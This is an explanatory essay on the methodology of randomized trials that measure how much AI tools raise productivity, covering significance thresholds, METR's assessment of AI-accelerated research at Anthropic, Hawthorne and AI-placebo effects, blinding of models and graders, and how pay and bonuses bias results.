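The same guidelines' threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims is most justified when most of the ideas researchers test don't work. Suppose they test 1,000 AI tools, only 100 of which have any effect, and each trial has 80% power. They detect 80 of the real effects. At the 5% threshold, they also get 45 false positives from the 900 tools that have no effect, so 36% of their positive results are wrong. At 0.005, if they enlarge the trials enough to keep the same power, they get four or five false positives, and about 5% of their positive results are wrong.

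According to the guidelines, early results in a new field can set precedents, and researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

Few firms have enough teams to run a trial at the 0.005 significance threshold. With 24 teams of eight, tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.55 to 0.75. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when no better estimate is available. Without a baseline measurement, detecting an effect of 0.4 takes about 44 teams at the 0.05 threshold and 75 at 0.005.

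A strict threshold can also exaggerate the effects that researchers report. If AI's true effect is 0.3 and the trial has 24 teams, the estimate has to be at least 0.59, nearly double the true effect, to reach p < 0.005. Only about one trial in ten would produce an estimate that large. If journals or companies published only those trials, readers would greatly overestimate AI's effect.

An employer rarely needs to know whether the effect is exactly zero. Suppose the firm's trial estimates a gain of 0.6 reports per person per month, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.4. The p-value is about 0.13, which meets neither threshold. But if a gain of 0.2 reports would cover the cost of the licences, and the firm has no other information, there is roughly an 85% chance that they are worth buying. Buying them could be sensible, especially if the firm can cancel later, but the evidence is too weak to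 announce that AI makes teams more productive.

The guidelines recommend reporting exact p-values, effect sizes and 95% intervals alongside the threshold, and using words such as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of a simple pass or fail. A reasonable rule is to use the strict threshold for general claims based on a single trial and the interval for the firm's own decision. In trials of dangerous capabilities, small teams or rare successes already make real effects easy to miss, and a stricter threshold would make them even easier to miss.

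### When there is only one organisation

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the extreme case. It covered one organisation and had no random assignment, so there were no alternative assignments to count.

METR did have a great deal of other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, at a staffing level of about two and a half full-time people. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes not only the interviews and computing figures but also measurements from different stages of model training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

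The main public measurement was a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast this number grew between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it had grown since.

| | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
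| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

The confidence interval doesn't cover the main uncertainty, which is what would have happened without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or roughly 1.7. The 1.2 comes from judgement because there was no control group to estimate it from. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than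 AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the rise is regression to the mean.

Other AI companies can't serve as a control group because they use AI in their research too. According to Bot Mutiny, the lower figure of 1.4 has at least two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

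Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the full version.

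Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If these two inputs matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

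Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions, and developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

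The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of the change AI caused. Anthropic could learn more by randomising the order in which its research teams get each new internal model. But those teams share discoveries and computing power, so even this trial would measure AI's effect on each team's work more reliably than its effect on the pace of the whole company.

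## Observation, expectation and trials that cannot be blinded

Blinding a trial means hiding from people which arm they are in. Drug trials can do this by giving the control arm an inactive pill, but people in an AI trial can tell almost at once whether they have a chatbot. Participants can therefore rarely be blinded, and their results may reflect how they feel about their arm as well as what the AI does. According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers can treat users' expectations either as a bias to remove or as part of how AI works in practice.

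### How people react to being in a trial

Several reactions can change a trial's result, and they don't all push it the same way.

| Reaction | What happens | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne effect | People behave differently because they know someone is studying them | None, if both arms react equally |
| Expectancy effect | People perform differently because of what they expect the AI to do | Usually upwards, but overconfidence could lower it |
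| Novelty | A new tool is exciting for a few weeks | Upwards at first, then fading |
| Compensatory rivalry | People without AI work harder to prove they can manage | Downwards |
| Resentful demoralisation | People without AI feel cheated and stop trying | Upwards |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about rivalry and demoralisation in the control arm, but its examples are invented and it doesn't estimate how large either effect is.

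If these reactions simply add to or subtract from performance, then

measured uplift = true uplift + (reaction in the AI arm − reaction in the control arm)

Suppose AI adds 10 points to a quality score. If being watched adds 5 points in both arms, the measured effect is still 10 + 5 − 5 = 10. But if being watched adds 8 points in the control arm, whose members feel challenged, and only 2 in the AI arm, the measured effect is 10 + 2 − 8 = 4. Recruiting more people wouldn't correct this bias.

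A French trial shows why a control arm helps. It tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms persuaded patients to have a flu vaccination. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, report no difference between the arms. Vaccination rose by about 3% in both, while it fell by 2.4% across the district. They suspected a Hawthorne effect, although surgeries that volunteer for a trial may also differ from the rest. Either way, without a control arm the rise would have looked like an effect of the posters and pamphlets.

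Equal reactions to being watched don't guarantee that the result will hold outside the trial. Suppose employees check every AI draft carefully while researchers are watching, and the AI adds 10 points. Once the researchers leave, they paste the drafts in unread, and the AI adds only 4. The trial correctly measured the effect under observation, but that effect overstates what the firm will gain.

### What happened at Hawthorne

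The Hawthorne effect is named after a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 to see whether it affected output. In the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the room got darker. Most scholars thought the data had been destroyed until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009).

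The usual story turned out to be wrong. Output rose sharply on the days when the lighting changed, but those days were always Mondays, and output rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. In the second round of experiments, the engineers varied the light in only one of three rooms. Output there peaked at about 20% above its original level, but it also rose substantially in the other two rooms.

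Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler Hawthorne effect. In one analysis, output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were under way, but the difference disappeared when they added finer controls for room and month. Workers also responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight. That fits a Hawthorne effect, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

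Later studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure it, all but one in health research. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect. For studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If 50% of people would do something unobserved, that ratio implies that about 54% would do it when studied. For the five randomised trials in this analysis, the ratio was 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), which implies about 51.5% in the same example.

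The studies' results varied too much for these averages to mean much. In some studies people filled in questionnaires, and in others someone watched them work. McCambridge and colleagues doubt that there is a single Hawthorne effect. In a companion paper, *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) propose that broader term instead.

Berkhout and colleagues reviewed 15 more recent studies of outpatients, primary care and healthy people, and found a larger overall ratio of 1.41. The ratio was only 1.04 (0.99 to 1.09) in the eight studies with better evidence, compared with 1.79 in the seven weaker ones, so the big Hawthorne effects seem to come mostly from weak studies. I would hesitate to assume that the effect is small in an office, though, because neither review covers settings much like a team of eight writing reports. Even a modest reaction in each arm can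 create a larger bias if they react in opposite directions.

### When people only think they have AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectations by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues did this with word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), in two online experiments with 369 and 100 people. They told some participants that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, for example by analysing their faces through a webcam, but nothing adapted. People expected to do better with the sham AI, and in the second experiment they still believed afterwards that they had. Their error rates didn't change significantly in either experiment.

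A laboratory experiment found a small effect on performance itself. In *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), 66 people identified letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. When they thought an AI was adjusting the pace, they responded about 1% faster (604 milliseconds on average against 611) and slightly more accurately (90.1% against 89.4%). Practice made more than three times as much difference to speed, with people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The gain with the supposed AI was no smaller among people who later said they had doubted it, which makes me less sure that expectation caused the gain.

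Kloft and colleagues told half their participants that the system had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users, but those participants still expected to do better with it. A trial therefore can't rely on a sober briefing to remove the expectancy effect.

In the most recent sham experiment, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary mouse under three conditions, in random order. One condition had no support and two had supposed AI support, including one in which the students rested a hand on a fake biosensor. With the supposed AI support, their expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but their speed, accuracy and reported workload didn't change significantly. With only 28 students, the experiment could have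 missed a small benefit. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −1% to +4% for the biosensor's effect on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, which is compatible with the 1% found by Kloft and colleagues.

Enthusiasm has little room to affect performance on these simple tasks. Someone who expects a chatbot to help may ask it more questions or give up on it less quickly, which could change their work much more than enthusiasm changes a mouse click.

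*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary AI use. The researchers gave 162 people one of six real language models and told two thirds of them that they had a better or worse model than they did. Each person used the model to describe a picture for an image generator, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. People who thought they had a better model rated it more highly before using it, and using it narrowed the gap but did not close it. How much someone's opinion of the model changed had no detectable relationship with the quality of their work.

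The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and their submissions were closer to the model's wording. People with an undersold model collaborated with it more.

Morabito and colleagues provide good evidence that quality depended on the true model, but their conclusion that it did not depend on the description is too strong. Moving up one level in the true model raised quality by an estimated 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for the description (p = 0.28). The interval for the description's effect runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the description could have mattered nearly as much as the model. The scores were also noisy. GPT-5 did the grading, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's, which was about as well as the people agreed with one another.

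Expectations clearly distort what people say about an AI. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the sham experiments, expectations appear to have only a small effect on finished work, so they are unlikely to explain a 20% or 30% gain, though they could explain a 2% gain.

### Hiding the model instead of the AI

Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a real system with a sham one, much as drug trials use a placebo, so that both groups expect help. Suppose people score 60 with no AI, 63 with the sham and 70 with the real system. The uplift is 10 points, of which expectation accounts for 3.

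Giving the control group an inactive version works for software that adjusts something in the background, but participants would notice if a chatbot never answered. A more practical option is to give both groups a working chatbot and hide which model is behind it. A trial like METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 could do this. With the names hidden, neither group feels pressure to match a model's reputation, and nobody feels left out.

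Users may still guess the model from its speed or style, so researchers should ask them at the end which one they thought they had. When a trial compares AI with unaided work, hiding the model doesn't help, but researchers can ask people before the assignment how much they expect AI to help, then check whether the measured gain is concentrated among the optimists. If it is, their expectations may explain the gain, but optimists may also be better at using AI.

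### Blinded graders and analysts

Graders can be blinded to who had AI, even when participants can't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying data from the work, shuffling it, and using graders who have no other role in the study. This prevents a researcher who is enthusiastic about AI from giving the AI arm higher marks, provided that graders can't recognise its work from the content.

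Graders can often tell which reports were written with AI, because AI-assisted writing tends to have a recognisable style, and at Procter & Gamble it was also more than twice as long. Suppose graders think that 80% of the AI arm's reports and 20% of the control arm's are AI-written, and take 5 points off each report they suspect. The AI arm then loses 4 points on average and the control arm loses 1, so a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7. If fluent prose impresses the graders and they add 5 points to those reports instead, the measured gain is 13.

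Researchers could have an editor rewrite all the work in one style before grading, but if clients value clear writing, this removes part of what the AI contributed. It's better to add outcomes that style can't affect, such as whether a report's figures are correct or a program passes its tests.

Analysts can also work blind. Someone else labels the arms X and Y, and the analysts settle on exclusions and a statistical model before learning which is which. This stops them from choosing, perhaps without noticing, the analysis that gives the answer they hoped for. In an AI trial, chatbot queries in the usage logs may reveal which arm is which, so the logs should stay in a separate file until the main analysis is finished.

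### Equal attention and less intrusive measurement

Training can raise expectations as well as skills, so the control arm should have an equally long session on its existing tools, ideally with the same trainer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also suggests giving the control arm an identical interface with the AI features switched off. These measures don't make the two sessions equally exciting. The control training also changes the comparison, because a firm that doesn't buy AI probably won't train everyone on its existing tools.

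Routine records help reduce the Hawthorne effect. The example firm already logs when each report reaches a client, so it can measure output without diaries, screen recordings or an observer in the room. People may still know they are in a trial, but they have fewer reminders of it.

Records from before the trial, and from teams outside it, can also show how the control arm reacted. If control teams drop from 60 reports a month to 56 as soon as they learn they won't get AI, while teams in another office stay at 60, discouragement is a likely cause. The comparison isn't randomised, so the drop is only a warning sign.

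To find out whether the measurement itself changes behaviour, the firm can randomly choose some teams in each arm to skip the diaries and interviews and measure them only at the end. Suppose the AI arm finishes 70 reports with diaries and 66 without, and the control arm finishes 64 and 60. The diaries add 4 reports in both arms, so the AI's effect is 6 either way. If the diaries had added 4 reports in only one arm, the firm would rely on the teams without them. But splitting 24 teams four ways leaves six in each group, far too few to detect a difference like that. The firm also can't use this method to measure the effect of knowing about the trial, since every team knows.

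Longer follow-up gives novelty time to wear off, but the team's growing skill with the AI can hide the decline. Suppose excitement adds 6 reports in the first month, 3 in the second and 1 in the third, while the AI itself adds 2, then 5, then 7 as the team gets better at using it. The measured gain would be 8 reports every month, so the effect would look constant, and a firm that stopped after one month would have overestimated the AI's own contribution fourfold. A control team that was cheerful in the first month may also be fed up by the sixth month.

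### Pay and bonuses

Payment affects how hard people try, and the effect can differ between the two arms. METR paid its developers by the hour, so finishing a task sooner earned them nothing extra. Hourly pay biases the comparison unless people are equally tempted to take their time in both arms.

Bonuses can create a bigger gap between results with and without AI. Suppose researchers offer one for finishing 8 reports in a month. Ben would normally finish 7 with AI and 6 without it. With AI, he is one report short of the bonus and stays late to get it. Without AI, he decides he can't reach it and goes home on time. The trial's estimate of the AI's effect then includes his overtime. If 8 reports is the firm's usual target, the overtime is a real consequence of having AI, but if the researchers invented the target, the overtime won't continue after the trial.

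A single prize for the best work has the same problem when people know that others have better tools. Procter & Gamble avoided it by picking winners within each condition. Morabito and colleagues offered $10 for the best submission on each task, and people who believed they had an outdated model may have thought the prize wasn't worth trying for.

In a team, the effect of a bonus also depends on whose output it rewards. If each person gets a bonus for their own drafts, AI users have an incentive to write more drafts but not to help with the review queue. A bonus for reports delivered by the whole team rewards both drafting and reviewing, though some members may leave the extra work to others.

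Even without a bonus, AI can change how much effort people put in by making the work more pleasant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging active time and reporting results with and without adjusting for it. This is useful, but the adjusted result shouldn't be the main one. Adjusting for effort would remove part of the AI's effect, and it could also introduce bias because the AI influenced who worked longer. If people with AI produce 15% more and work 10% longer, output per hour rises by only 4.5% (1.15 / 1.10), and an employer needs to know both the 15% and the 4.5%.

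### Is an unblinded result the right one?

Employees will still know they have AI after the trial ends, so an unblinded trial arguably measures the effect an employer cares about, which includes any confidence or enthusiasm the tool inspires. But it would be wrong to attribute that whole effect to the model, since the same software under a different name might have produced a different result.

I think the effect of AI users' expectations mostly counts as part of the benefit of adopting AI, but the control arm's reactions do not. Suppose the AI itself adds 7 reports, expecting it to help adds 3, and discouragement at being left out lowers the control arm's output by 4. The trial would measure an uplift of 14. If the firm then buys AI for everyone, it will gain 10 for as long as the staff stay optimistic, because nobody will be left out.

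An employer therefore does not need to control expectations, but should work hard to keep people in the control arm content and treat both arms alike. It should also introduce the tool in the trial as it would in an ordinary rollout. If the chief executive launches the pilot in person and everyone else later gets a login by email, the pilot participants' enthusiasm won't carry over to the rollout.

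User ratings collected with the model names showing are nearly worthless as evidence that a company's new model helps people more than its old one. To support that claim, the company needs to hide the names from users and have the finished work graded by people who don't know which model was used.

Trials of dangerous capabilities don't need to remove the expectations of participants who have AI when estimating total uplift, because a real attacker would also know that they had it. The problem is again the control arm. Participants discouraged by not having AI would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which might lead a company to add safeguards it didn't need. Rivalry is the more serious risk, because control participants determined to prove that they can manage without AI would make a dangerous model look safe.
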